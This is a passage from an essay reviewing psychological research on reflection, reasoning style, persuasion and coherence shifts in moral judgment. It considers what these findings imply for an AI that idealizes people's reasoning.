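For *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2024), the psychologist David Simpson gave students at the University of Alberta a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test and ten pairs of sacrificial dilemmas. Among the 168 students he kept in the analysis, test scores correlated 0.23 with U, the measure of concern for outcomes, and −0.02 with D, the measure of aversion to harm. The scores accounted for 5.3% of the variation in U and almost none of the variation in D. If both test scores and U followed bell curves, 57% of the students in the top half on the test would also be in the top half on U, compared with 43% of those in the bottom half.

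With 168 students, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.08 to 0.37, which corresponds to between under 1% and about 14% of the variation. The three-puzzle test is also a crude measure, with a reliability of 0.46 in this sample, where 1 would mean no random error. The standard correction for this would raise the share of variation in U linked to reflection from 5.3% to about 11.5%. The true link may therefore be stronger than the raw figure suggests, though most of the variation in U would still have some other source.

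Gouiran and Cova gave 428 US residents several measures of thinking style and found a different pattern. The table shows each measure's correlation with U, first for all participants and then without those who accepted harm in more than three of the ten cases where both concerns opposed it. In one of those cases, a driver would have to swerve into a group of schoolchildren to avoid a mother and her child.

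| Measure | Correlation with U | Variation explained | Correlation after exclusions | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-bias puzzles | 0.35 | 12.3% | 0.24 | 5.8% |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.30 | 9.0% | 0.17 | 2.9% |
| Faith in intuition | −0.10 | 1.0% | −0.02 | under 0.1% |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.00 | 0% | 0.12 | 1.4% |

The exclusions matter because carelessness can look like indifference to outcomes. Someone who clicks at random will reject about half the cases of each kind, as Hugo did, and get a U of 0. Careful readers also do better on belief-bias puzzles, so part of the 0.35 may reflect differences in attention. But dropping the careless respondents also removes many of the lowest U scores, which would shrink the correlation even if everyone had read carefully. Simpson's result is less open to this doubt because he checked whether his students had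 understood the dilemmas and dropped those who failed.

It is harder to explain why the Cognitive Reflection Test predicted U in Alberta but not in Gouiran and Cova's full sample. Familiarity with the puzzles, which is common online, does not seem to be the reason, because the correlation was no higher (−0.06) among participants who had seen at most one of them.

The largest set of studies supports a link but doesn't settle how large it is. In *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) first compared thinking style with answers to conventional dilemmas in 1,236 people. Some had judged the dilemmas years before they filled in the questionnaires, so the comparison depends on reasoning ability being fairly stable. The result was inconclusive, since the data were 2.45 times as likely if there was no link as if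 there was one.

Patil and colleagues then ran five studies using process dissociation, with 2,125 people in total. About half took a questionnaire or a set of puzzles. The others had played a game in which they chose, for example, between spaceships that flew to planets with treasure. Players could repeat whichever choice had just earned a reward, or they could work out which ship would now lead to the better planet. The game measures how much people plan without relying on what they say about themselves. When Patil and colleagues pooled all the measures, better or keener reasoners had a higher U, but there was no overall link with D. Only some of the measures had a statistically significant link with U on their own.

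Patil and colleagues also scanned the brains of 50 people and found that those who accepted more sacrifices had a thicker cortex in one part of the right prefrontal region, which is active in planning and self-control. This fits the dual-process theory, but the region has many functions, and they are cautious about what its thickness implies.

The lack of an overall link with D may hide differences between kinds of reflection. *Not all who ponder count costs* (Byrd and Conway, 2019) found in two studies that arithmetic puzzles such as Frederick's predicted only U, while logic puzzles predicted both U and D. People who were better at spotting invalid arguments were both more concerned about outcomes and more averse to harm. This fits poorly with a theory that reflection leads to concern for outcomes and feeling leads to aversion to harm. In Gouiran and Cova's survey, belief-bias scores likewise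 correlated 0.25 with D, but the correlation fell to 0.01 after the exclusions, so careless answers may explain the original result.

### Numbers, tolerance and callousness

One explanation for the arithmetic result is that some people are more comfortable with numbers. Sacrificial dilemmas contain numbers, so these people may give more weight to the difference between five deaths and one. In *Upon Reflection, Ep. 2*, a podcast about his paper with Conway, Nick Byrd suggests that utilitarian answers may be more influenced by mathematical information rather than more reflective as such.

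In *Can induced reflection affect moral decision-making?*, Spears, Okan and colleagues tested 230 students in Granada and 222 people online. Some took a cognitive reflection test, and others took a test of statistical numeracy whose questions have no tempting wrong answer. Both tests predicted utilitarian choices when participants got no feedback on their mistakes. Baron and colleagues similarly found that removing the tempting answers from their own puzzles did not weaken the link with utilitarian judgment. People who took longer over the puzzles also judged in a more utilitarian way.

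So the ability to override a first impression may not be what matters. Simpson replies with evidence that the Cognitive Reflection Test predicts efficient choices in social situations even after researchers account for numeracy. That shows the test measures something besides numeracy, but not that this other factor, rather than numeracy, correlates with U.

Baron and colleagues favour open-mindedness as the explanation. On their account, reflective people consider everything relevant from the start, including what will happen if they do nothing, rather than starting with an intuition against the sacrifice and then overcoming it. Both open-mindedness and utilitarian judgment were much less common among people who believe that morality comes from God and that thought can't help us understand it. This is a belief about how to reason, of the kind Flores allowed for when she asked whether styles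 are just beliefs. An AI could find out about it by asking, but whether idealization should change it depends on whether it is mistaken, which puzzle scores can't establish.

Another explanation is that most surveys ask whether a sacrifice is acceptable, while utilitarians think it is required. Royzman, Landy and Leeman (2015), in *Are thoughtful people more utilitarian?*, asked about both in two studies. High scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test tended to say that a person may either make the sacrifice or decline to, a pattern that Royzman and colleagues call moral minimalism. According to Gouiran and Cova, the correlations between test scores and this pattern were 0.17 and 0.29, or 2.9% and 8.4% of the variation. The correlations with the strict utilitarian pattern, on which the sacrifice is required, were −0.03 and −0.13. The correlation with willingness to make the sacrifice was 0.04,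 or less than 0.2% of the variation.

Landy and Royzman later proposed that reflective people notice more of the considerations on each side, and so hesitate to condemn either choice. If so, reasoning style affects which considerations enter a person's deliberation, and a list of the weights they give to each consideration would leave that out. But Gouiran and Cova point out that reflective people are also more permissive about choices that most people already accept. In their survey of 455 people, those with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were less likely to condemn someone for refusing a great sacrifice to help others, such as buying a house instead of giving the money to charity. The correlation was −0.14, so test scores accounted for about 2% of the variation in these judgments. If reflective people had been more permissive because they noticed more considerations, noticing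 the strangers' needs should have made them more critical here.

Gouiran and Cova therefore propose that reflective people are more lenient in general. They measured leniency with ten minor wrongs that had little justification, such as leaving a dog's mess in a park because it is cold and the bags are too far away. More lenient people scored higher on most of the tests of reflection, but the correlations were small (0.23 at most). Leniency accounted for only about 15% of the link between thinking style and tolerance of odd but harmless acts, such as having sex with a dead chicken.

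Leniency could be another part of reasoning style, a threshold for how bad an action has to be before someone calls it wrong. Two people who weigh moral considerations the same way but have different thresholds would agree about which option is best and disagree about whether the other is forbidden. An AI would then need to account for the threshold when working out what people would tolerate, but not what they would choose.

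The wording also changed the results among Gouiran and Cova's 428 participants. When participants were asked whether the sacrifice was the best option, acceptance correlated at 0.12 with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test and at −0.14 with belief-bias scores, even though both tests are meant to measure the same tendency.

The evidence counts most clearly against callousness as an explanation. If reflective people accepted sacrifices because they didn't mind hurting the victim, they should have a low D, but in Patil and colleagues' pooled results they don't. Conway reports that psychopathic traits go along with a lower D and a somewhat lower U, so psychopathy and reflection have different profiles even though both can lead to the same answer in a conventional dilemma. This conclusion relies on process dissociation, and so on the assumption that Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer reject.

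Simpson extended the method to cases in which people must sacrifice themselves, such as driving off a cliff to avoid hitting five people. In the paired case, the driver would die to save one person who is older than the driver. The self-sacrificial version of U correlated 0.21 with the Cognitive Reflection Test, which accounts for 4.5% of the variation. This version of U measures how much people's demands depend on the good the sacrifice does, not how much they demand, so the result is compatible with the finding that reflective people are less likely to condemn those who refuse a great sacrifice. Someone who condemns selfishness in 80% of the cases with five lives at stake and 50% of the cases with one scores 0.3. A more lenient person who condemns it in 40% and 0% scores 0.4.

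### Philosophers' views

Professional philosophers have spent years doing something like the reflection that idealization calls for. If differences in reasoning style disappear with enough careful thought, they should matter less in this group.

Philosophers' moral judgments tend to match their theories. Conway describes a survey of 273 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, in which consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, accepted sacrifices more often than deontologists did. Either theory or temperament could explain this. Kahane raises the possibility that Kantians reject pushing the man off the bridge because the idea horrifies them, and find the principle afterwards.

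In *Great Minds do not Think Alike* (2022), Byrd compared reflection with philosophical views in two surveys of 1,299 people, including philosophers and laypeople. Those who did better on reflection tests were more likely to accept harming one person to save others in the trolley problem. But he could no longer detect most of the links between reflection and philosophical views after he controlled for numeracy, open-mindedness, personality, philosophical training, age and gender. A few remained, such as the link between less reflective thinking and belief in God.

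Yaden and Anderson (2021), in *The psychology of philosophy*, surveyed 314 professional philosophers and found little sign that personality or demographics predicted their views, though interest in numbers did predict consequentialism. We would expect this result if the numeracy explanation is right and philosophical training doesn't erase the difference, but also if people who like numbers were consequentialists before they studied philosophy. A single survey isn't enough to tell whether interest in numbers continues to influence philosophers' views or whether they committed to those views early.

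In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman varied the order in which philosophers and other people read moral cases, including trolley cases. The order changed philosophers' judgments roughly as much as other people's, and it also changed which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. In their 2015 study, the effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the problem or already had a stable opinion about it. Asking participants to pause and consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce it either.

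This is path dependence in people who know the arguments well. But it gives little support to the idea that the path depends on personal style, because the groups showed effects of similar size. If seeing *Bridge* first makes most people stricter about *Switch*, an AI could include that tendency in the shared reasoning. It would need personal information only if some philosophers were consistently more susceptible than others, and we can't tell that from average effects.

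### From today's correlations to ideal reflection

In a linear fit to Simpson's results, the average U is about 0.29 for students who solved none of the three puzzles and 0.42 for those who solved all three. If reflection makes people care more about outcomes, an idealization that made everyone as reflective as the best scorers would raise the first group's average to 0.42. That would remove the effect of this one difference in style, and an AI could build the higher level of reflection into the shared reasoning. But about 95% of the variation in U would remain, because puzzle scores explained only 5.3% of it.

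The same line could have appeared without any such effect. Perhaps some families teach their children both to enjoy puzzles and to judge actions by how many lives they save. In that case, teaching the other students to solve the puzzles would leave their average U at 0.29. The influence might also run from moral judgment to reasoning style. Byrd (2025), in *Reflection-Philosophy Order Effects and Correlations Across Samples*, tested people on reflection and on ten philosophical thought experiments. Taking the reflection test first did not change their philosophical decisions, but making those decisions first improved their test scores. Paxton, Ungar and Greene reported in 2012 that solving the puzzles first could make moral answers more utilitarian, but several later studies did not find this effect.

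A thinking style can also matter when its correlation with moral judgments is weak. Dana's strong preference for simple theories led her to adopt *No Killing* and reject *Switch*. Someone with the same preference who began by accepting most sacrifices might adopt the equally simple principle of always saving the greater number. In a survey of many such people, a preference for simplicity might not correlate at all with accepting sacrifices, even though it had determined each person's conclusion. The correlation would reveal the influence of a style only if that style pushed most people in the same direction.

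As Simpson explains, Greene thinks that intuitions are reliable only where evolution, culture or personal experience has trained them by trial and error. For unfamiliar problems, he recommends deliberate reasoning, and he sees the link between reflection and utilitarian judgment as a reason to favour utilitarian answers. If he is right, an idealized person should rely less on an aversion to pushing someone off a bridge to save others.

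But someone can also think carefully about an intuition and keep it. Micah Lott objects to Greene that a judgment's origin doesn't settle whether it is justified. His example is incest between people who use birth control. The feeling that it is wrong may have evolved because inbreeding harms children, but a person who knows this may still conclude, after thinking it over, that it is wrong. In a survey, that person would give the same answer as someone who had never questioned the feeling.

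## Experiments that give people time to think or new arguments

To test whether a way of thinking produces moral judgments or is only correlated with them, psychologists randomly assign some people to receive a prompt to reflect or a new argument to read. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so if their judgments then differ by more than chance would explain, the prompt or argument caused the difference.

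These experiments show whether reflection or a new argument changes people's judgments on average. An AI could build an average change into the shared reasoning, as it could with the order effects among philosophers. The split assumption is in doubt only if the same argument changes people's judgments by different amounts because they reason differently.

The effect of an argument on one person is

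effect on Ben = Ben's view after hearing it − the view he would have had without it

Nobody can observe the same person's view both with and without hearing an argument, so researchers compare the average view of people who heard it with the average view of people who didn't. Suppose the argument raises average support for a policy by 5 points on a 100-point scale. That average would be the same if everyone moved by 5 points, if half moved by 10 points and the rest didn't move, or if half moved 20 points towards the policy and the rest moved 10 points away from it.

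If people react differently, their views should end up more spread out, but the extra spread is hard to detect. Suppose the standard deviation of people's views is 20 points. If half of them move by 10 points and half stay put, regardless of where they started, the standard deviation rises only to 20.6. A study would need 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, but about 8,500 per group for the same chance of detecting the extra spread. It is more practical to measure people's reasoning style beforehand and check whether reflective people move further than others, or to give each person many arguments.

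### Solving puzzles before judging

*Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), by Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene, reports the best-known attempt to make people reflect. Participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test either before or after judging three dilemmas. In one, a submarine captain can save his crew only by shooting an injured man who will die anyway. In another, a mother hiding from soldiers must smother her crying baby to save herself and the people with her. The third was a version of *Bridge*. Participants rated each sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

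In *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, Pereira (2024) found an average rating of 3.77 in the puzzles-first group and 3.25 in the other group. If ratings followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the puzzles-first group would be above the other group's average. The difference barely reached statistical significance.

The correlations matter more for the split assumption. Among people who did the puzzles first, those who solved more of them accepted more sacrifices (*r* = 0.39), but there was no such link among people who judged the dilemmas first (*r* = −0.03). If this pattern is real, the puzzles changed the judgments of good solvers more than those of poor solvers, so the effect of a prompt to reflect depended on how the person reasoned.

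Later researchers mostly failed to reproduce either result. In 2017, Attie and Knobe tested about 300 people and found averages of 3.19 and 2.99, a difference that chance could easily produce, and a correlation of only 0.08 in the puzzles-first group. In Fereday's 2019 replication, the puzzles-first group accepted slightly fewer sacrifices than the other group (3.54 against 3.66). Paxton and colleagues reported a large effect in 2014 with a different dilemma, but their comparison of averages seems to rest on only 17 people.

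Pereira tried to make the experiment work with less familiar puzzles that required less arithmetic. One was "How many of each animal did Moses take on the ark?" The answer is none, because it was Noah's ark. The attempt had 160 participants after exclusions, and Gouiran and Cova cite it as part of the evidence that the effect is hard to replicate.

Pereira planned to exclude anyone who solved no puzzles, which could bias the comparison. Byrd found that people do better on reflection tests after making philosophical decisions. If that happens here, the rule would remove more of the weaker reasoners from the puzzles-first group, and the two remaining groups would no longer be alike.

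Gouiran and Cova suggest that these methods may fail to make people reflect, citing work by Byrd and an experiment by Jaquet and Cova. A participant can answer "ten cents" to the first puzzle and move on without reconsidering it. To interpret a null result, an experimenter needs separate evidence that the prompt increased reflection, such as better performance on a fresh set of puzzles. Otherwise, the result could mean either that reflection made no difference or that participants didn't reflect more than usual.

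Experiments that reduce the time available have also given mixed results. Time pressure made people less utilitarian in some experiments, more utilitarian in others, and had no effect in others. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, selective citation has made the evidence that reflection produces utilitarian judgment look more consistent than it is.

One time-pressure result does concern differences between people. Researchers using process dissociation found that time pressure reduced aversion to harm among religious participants. This may be because religious people reason differently, or because they hold explicit rules that take time to recall and apply. If the rules explain the result, an AI would need to know them, but it might be able to apply them the same way it applies anyone else's.

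### Asking people for reasons

Giving people more time doesn't control what they think about. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) told some participants to think about reasons that would justify their answers and others to trust their gut reactions. Everyone then judged 48 dilemmas, with 12 scenarios in four versions each. The versions differed in whether the action would cause harm or prevent it, and whether its good effects outweighed its bad ones.

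Their method, the CNI model, extends process dissociation. It assumes that consequences settle an answer with probability C. When they don't, a moral norm settles it with probability N, by ruling out actions that cause harm and requiring actions that prevent it. If neither settles the answer, the person favours doing nothing with probability I. When an action's benefits are greater than its costs, this gives

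P(accept an action that causes harm) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

P(accept an action that prevents harm) = C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves (1 − C)N. Dividing by 1 − C gives N, which measures how much a person's answers depend on whether the action causes or prevents harm.

| Experiment | People | N, gut reaction | N, reasons | C, gut reaction | C, reasons |
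|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults online | 165 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| US students in a laboratory | 249 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| UK adults online | 503 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Thinking about reasons raised N in all three experiments. It raised C only among the students, and that effect was barely significant. This fits poorly with the dual-process theory, which predicts that reasoning should mainly make people more sensitive to consequences. The conventional measure, how often people accept harm for the greater good, showed no significant effect in any of the experiments.

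A third group in the UK experiment took a moment to think about their gut reactions. Their N was 0.59, about the same as for people who trusted their gut, so pausing was not enough to raise N. In the first two experiments, the people who thought about reasons also took no longer than the others, once Ng and colleagues had removed unusually slow participants.

Participants in the reasons groups expected to explain some of their answers at the end, while the others knew they would not have to. This difference could also account for the result, because people who expect to explain themselves may prefer answers that are easy to defend, and "it is wrong to kill" is easier to defend than a calculation of how many people will die.

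Critics also question the measure, because apparent effects on N or C may come from how people interpret ambiguous dilemmas (*Consequences, norms, and inaction*). Suppose a scenario says that torturing a prisoner will save lives. Thinking about reasons might give a participant time to doubt this. If she then rejects the torture, her answer will look like greater respect for a norm, even though she has only changed her mind about the consequences.

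Either way, the effect is small compared with the differences between people. In the UK experiment, when people were asked for reasons, about 0.6 more of every 12 answers depended on whether the action caused or prevented harm. If N followed a bell curve, about 64% of the reasons group would be above the gut-reaction group's average, compared with 50% if the instruction had no effect. Earlier research found that a person's C and N stay fairly stable, with correlations above 0.8 between tests. So Gita's usual N predicts her answers better than whether someone has asked her for reasons.

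But Ng and colleagues complicate the idea of idealizing people by giving them more time. If an idealized Gita spent a year preparing to justify her views to others, she might become stricter about norms than if she spent the year examining her intuitions. Designers would have to choose which of the two she does, even if everyone responded to the two instructions in the same way.

### Strong and weak arguments

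In their second experiment, Paxton, Ungar and Greene had participants read about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex, followed by either a strong or a weak argument defending it. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding causes birth defects, and that the couple had removed this risk by using contraception. The weak argument was that sex between them would add to the love in the world. Some participants could answer at once, while others had to wait two minutes.

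The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among people who had to wait. On average, the delay seems to have made people more sensitive to the strength of an argument.

Someone can move a long way after hearing an argument without being good at telling strong ones from weak ones. Suppose Ines moves 12 points towards a conclusion after a strong argument and 10 points after a weak one. Jon moves 6 points after a strong argument and stays where he is after a weak one. Ines moves further, but Jon is better at telling the arguments apart, by 6 points to 2. A rough model for each person is

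movement = a + b × strength

where *a* is how far the person moves whatever the argument, and *b* is how much more they move when it is stronger. An idealization could reasonably lower Ines's *a*, since most people don't want weak arguments to sway them. It is less clear whether it should change Jon's *b*. He may be too stubborn about good arguments, or he may be suitably cautious.

Each of Paxton's participants read only one argument, so the experiment can't estimate *a* or *b* for any individual. The average result is consistent with two minutes of thought helping everyone equally, but also with it helping some people a great deal and others not at all. Someone also has to decide which argument is strong. If the strong argument is the one that most people find persuasive, a person with sound but unusual standards will look bad at judging arguments.

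The incest case became famous because of *moral dumbfounding*, in which people keep condemning an act but can't give a reason they can defend when questioned. As *Reasons or Rationalisations* explains, they may fall back on "it's just wrong" or "because it's incest". Jonathan Haidt took this as evidence that people usually reach a moral judgment by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. If he is right, arguing against those reasons shouldn't change their judgments much.

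But people may reject the argument because they don't accept its premises. Stanley et al. (2019) found that many people were sensitive to the likelihood of harm when they judged supposedly harmless taboo violations. Someone who suspects the brother and sister will be hurt has a reason to condemn them, even if the story says they won't be. Her resistance then comes from a belief about the case, so it isn't evidence of an unusual reasoning style. An AI could ask her about that belief. This explanation may not cover everyone, because few people consistently apply the principle that harm makes an act wrong.

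### Reasons that come after a decision

People may handle an argument differently once they have committed to a choice. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had participants choose between two options in a moral dilemma. The participants then considered reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other option, or both, and chose again.

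Reasons for the other option made people somewhat more likely to switch, but most kept their original choice whatever they read. The first decision predicted the final one far better than the reasons did. People also rated reasons that supported their own choice more favourably.

Personal weights could produce those ratings even without a biased reasoning style. Ben gives a promise more weight than his neighbour's welfare, so he would naturally find a reason about the promise better than one about the neighbour, even if he assessed both fairly. To find evidence of bias, an experimenter would have to show that Ben rates reasons by which side they support, after allowing for what he cares about. One way would be to choose a side at random, persuade Ben to adopt it, and see whether he then rates the reasons for that side more highly.

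Moral principles may be easier to change than verdicts about cases. In two experiments reported in 2015, Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel asked people to consider a dilemma in which nearly everyone thinks it wrong to do what would produce the most good. That verdict contradicted a utilitarian principle that the participants had otherwise strongly endorsed. After considering this one dilemma, they endorsed the principle less, and the change lasted for several hours.

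This resembles a step towards reflective equilibrium, and on average people trusted the case over the principle. Eli would do the same, because he cares about keeping his starting views. Dana might keep the principle and give up her verdict. A fall in the group's average endorsement doesn't show how many people reason like Dana. An AI that assumed everyone trusts cases would get the answer wrong for those people.

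Experimenters also have to allow for judgments that change without any intervention. Rehren (2020) compared how stable people's answers were for sacrificial dilemmas and for two moral questionnaires. The different kinds of judgment were about equally stable, and the changes that did occur were hard to explain as responses to reasons. Someone who changes their answer after hearing an argument might therefore have changed it anyway. A control group lets researchers correct for this when they estimate the argument's average effect, but it can't show which individuals the argument changed.

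### Different groups, similar movements

The strongest evidence that people respond to arguments alike comes from political science. A common view, known as *motivated reasoning*, is that people twist new information to fit what they already want to believe. In the most extreme form of this, called backlash, an argument against someone's position makes them hold it more firmly. If people typically reasoned this way, their responses to the same argument would differ greatly depending on what they believed beforehand.

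In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) draws on many randomized experiments to argue that when people read facts or arguments for a policy, supporters and opponents typically both move a little towards it. The usual change is about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. The pattern holds for Republicans and Democrats, young and old, men and women, Black and white Americans, and people with more and less education.

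In one experiment, Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby had people read a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul argued for a flat tax, mainly because it would be fairer. Participants rated the policy from 1 to 7. Among 860 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, the article raised Republicans' support by 1.13 points and Democrats' by 0.54. Among 518 policy professionals, it raised Republicans' support by 0.52 points and Democrats' by 0.29. Without the article, the parties were more than a point apart in the online sample and almost two and a half points apart among the professionals.

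The groups moved in the same direction on average, as Coppock predicted, but by different amounts. In the online sample, Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, and the gap of 0.59 points is more than twice its standard error of 0.25. Ten days later, Republicans had kept 80% of the effect and Democrats 58%, leaving increases of about 0.90 and 0.31 points, so the Republican increase was now almost three times the Democratic one.

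Coppock calls the strong claim, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, trivially easy to disprove. The weaker claim is that information doesn't move groups in opposite directions, and none of the experiments in the book found that it did. Other researchers have reported backlash, which Coppock accepts has probably happened but thinks is rare.

Even when an argument moves people by different amounts, they may be reasoning the same way. Suppose an argument makes everyone multiply their odds that a policy is fair by 1.5. Someone who starts at 50% rises 10 points to 60%, while someone who starts at 10% rises about 4 points to just over 14%. Both have followed Bayes' theorem with the same likelihood ratio. The flat-tax results could therefore reflect shared reasoning applied to different starting beliefs, which would help a defender of the split assumption.

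Coppock also explains why people might seem more biased than they are. Readers often dislike messages that oppose their views and call the arguments poor, even when they move slightly towards the message. Researchers may mistake this dislike for a refusal to be persuaded. Such small shifts may help reconcile Coppock's results with those of Stanley and colleagues, whose participants had to choose between two options. A person whose confidence in a decision falls from 80% to 75% will still make the same choice.

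These experiments test short messages about public policy. Coppock's claim covers the facts and arguments in them but not *group cues*, such as the news that Republicans in Congress support a bill, which can push supporters of the two parties in opposite directions. The two are sometimes hard to separate. For instance, the flat-tax article identified Paul as a Republican, though Coppock thinks it worked mainly through its arguments. In real deliberation, arguments often come with such cues, because people hear them from friends, priests and politicians whom they trust or distrust. Flores counts whom a person trusts as part of their epistemic style. Setting the cues aside makes it easier to see how people respond to the argument itself, but leaves out one way style might matter.

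### From groups to individuals

Parallel movement between groups is good evidence against one version of the objection to the split assumption, namely that people on opposite sides of an issue reason so differently that the same argument drives them apart. It is much weaker evidence that individuals respond alike, because sorting people by party does not sort them by reasoning style. If both parties contain the same mix of people like Ana, who revise their views readily, and people like Ben, who seldom do, the parties will move by the same amount however much Ana and Ben differ.

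Sorting them by education comes closer. But suppose 70% of graduates and 50% of other people are ready revisers, who move 10 points after a typical argument, and everyone else does not move. Graduates then move by 7 points on average and non-graduates by 5. Most researchers would call those effects similar, even though some people in each group move by 10 points and others by none. With the standard deviation of 20 points from before, it would take more than 12,000 people to detect the difference between the groups reliably.

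Another approach is to tailor the argument to the reader, which should work better than a generic message if people differ in what persuades them. Argyle et al. (2025) tested this with political messages written by AI. Some were customized to the reader, and others were interactive exchanges meant to make people think harder about the argument. The messages changed attitudes, but neither customizing them nor making them interactive added much to the effect of a single generic message.

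This counts somewhat in favour of shared reasoning, but it would count for more if the AI had been given information about how each reader reasons. The fact that Ben is a middle-aged Democrat might help it choose a topic he cares about, but wouldn't show that he looks for counterexamples or distrusts statistics. The AI may also have made poor use of the information it had. Finally, the same argument could be the most persuasive one for both Ben and Ana, even if it changes Ana's view twice as much.

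To measure one person's argument sensitivity directly, a researcher would have to give that person strong and weak arguments on different topics and compare how far each kind moved their answers. This would take a lot of arguments, because people's answers drift. Suppose Jon's answer to the same question typically varies by 10 points from one day to the next, even when he has heard nothing new. With 20 strong and 20 weak arguments, the estimate of how well he tells them apart would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, nearly as large as the true figure of 6. With 80 of each, the error would fall to about 2.2 points. That is small enough to distinguish him from someone who can't tell strong arguments from weak ones at all, but too large to distinguish him reliably from Ines.

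A researcher could use fewer arguments by pooling data from many people and assuming that most of them are fairly similar. This works well for typical people but less well for unusual ones, because it pulls their estimates towards the average. Jon would also have to keep reasoning in the same way through all 160 arguments, and hearing that many might well change how he responds to later ones.

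## Experiments in which reasoning changes the weights it uses

In the weights-only model, people bring weights to a problem and their reasoning does not change those weights. Psychologists have tested this by measuring what people think of each consideration before, during and after a decision. They found that considerations push people towards a conclusion, and that the conclusion they are approaching also changes how strong the considerations seem.

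### A libel case

Holyoak and Simon had students judge an invented lawsuit in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999). An investor, Smith, posts a gloomy message online about a software company, Quest. Quest's share price collapses, and the company goes bankrupt and sues him for libel. The two sides disagree on six points. Some are factual, such as whether Smith acted out of spite. Others concern law or policy, such as whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

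Before hearing about the lawsuit, the students rated similar claims one at a time, as unrelated questions about other companies and people. They then read the case, gave a verdict, and rated the claims again as arguments in the lawsuit. On a scale from −5 (for Smith) to 5 (for Quest), the first ratings averaged 0.37 among the 26 students who would later decide for Quest and −0.20 among the 22 who would decide for Smith. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56, so the gap grew from 0.57 to 2.98. Psychologists call this a *coherence shift*. The students' views on the six points were only weakly related at first, but afterwards those who favoured Quest on one point tended to favour it on all six.

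The shift starts before people reach a verdict, so it isn't just a way of justifying one afterwards. When some students had to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, their ratings moved while they waited. In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) told 125 students only to memorize the case. The gap between students who would later decide for opposite sides still grew from 0.77 to 2.18 before anyone mentioned a decision. A group that rated the claims twice without reading the case showed no shift.

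Since the students chose their own verdicts, the future Quest supporters might have favoured Quest all along, and their first ratings might have been too rough to show it. Holyoak and Simon therefore randomly gave 64 students one of two versions of Smith's past, either a history of honest criticism or a history of manipulating companies. Of the students who read about the dishonest Smith, 78% decided for Quest, compared with 28% of those who read about the honest Smith. Ratings on points other than his motive also moved, from −0.27 to 0.93 with the dishonest Smith and from 0.01 to −0.71 with the honest one.

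Some of this may be ordinary inference, because a dishonest man is more likely to have posted a false message. Holyoak and Simon found that a statistical model in which Smith's past affected the other arguments through the verdict fitted better than one in which it affected them directly. But for the two points with the least logical connection to his character, the Internet comparison and the regulation of online speech, the differences between the groups could have been due to chance. Job offers give a cleaner test, because one attractive feature of a job is hardly evidence about how unpleasant its commute is. *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* reports that one feature that decisively favoured a job was enough to raise people's ratings of its other features and lower their ratings of the rival job's features.

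### How a network could produce the shift

Holyoak and Simon explain these results with a network in which each consideration and each possible conclusion is a node. A node's activation represents how strongly the person currently accepts that consideration or conclusion. Supporting links connect nodes that fit together, and opposing links connect nodes that conflict. Activation flows along every link in both directions, so a consideration and the conclusion it supports strengthen each other. A program updates the nodes repeatedly until their activations stop changing.

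Suppose Kim faces the same choice on Saturday as Ana and Ben, and starts with the same weights, 0.6 for the promise and 0.4 for the neighbour's welfare. Her network has four nodes, *promise*, *welfare*, *keep* (keep her word) and *drive* (drive the neighbour to hospital). Supporting links have a strength of 0.4. The opposing link is 0.6 between the conclusions and 0.1 between the considerations. In each round the program calculates

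promise = 0.6 + 0.4 × keep − 0.1 × welfare

welfare = 0.4 + 0.4 × drive − 0.1 × promise

keep = 0.4 × promise − 0.6 × drive

drive = 0.4 × welfare − 0.6 × keep

Both conclusions start at 0. In the first round, *keep* rises to 0.24 and *drive* to 0.16. Because *keep* is ahead, it then pushes *drive* down and strengthens *promise*, which strengthens *keep* further. After about 30 rounds the values hardly change.

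| Node | Start | Settled | Settled, with the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Welfare | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Keep | 0 | 0.325 | −0.35 |
| Drive | 0 | −0.075 | 0.60 |

Kim keeps her word, and the gap between her weights has doubled. In the last column, she learns that her friend's new flat is up six flights of stairs. This makes her less keen to go, which subtracts 0.15 from *keep* and adds 0.15 to *drive* in every round. Kim now drives the neighbour, and she has come to give the promise less weight than the neighbour's welfare, even though the stairs have no bearing on how much a promise matters.

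In the example, a wider starting gap in Kim's network produces a bigger shift, but *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* found that when people chose between snacks, the shift was bigger if they had initially rated the two options more similarly. Holyoak and Simon's 14-node network fits this result better because it pushes the winning side close to the maximum even when its initial lead is tiny.

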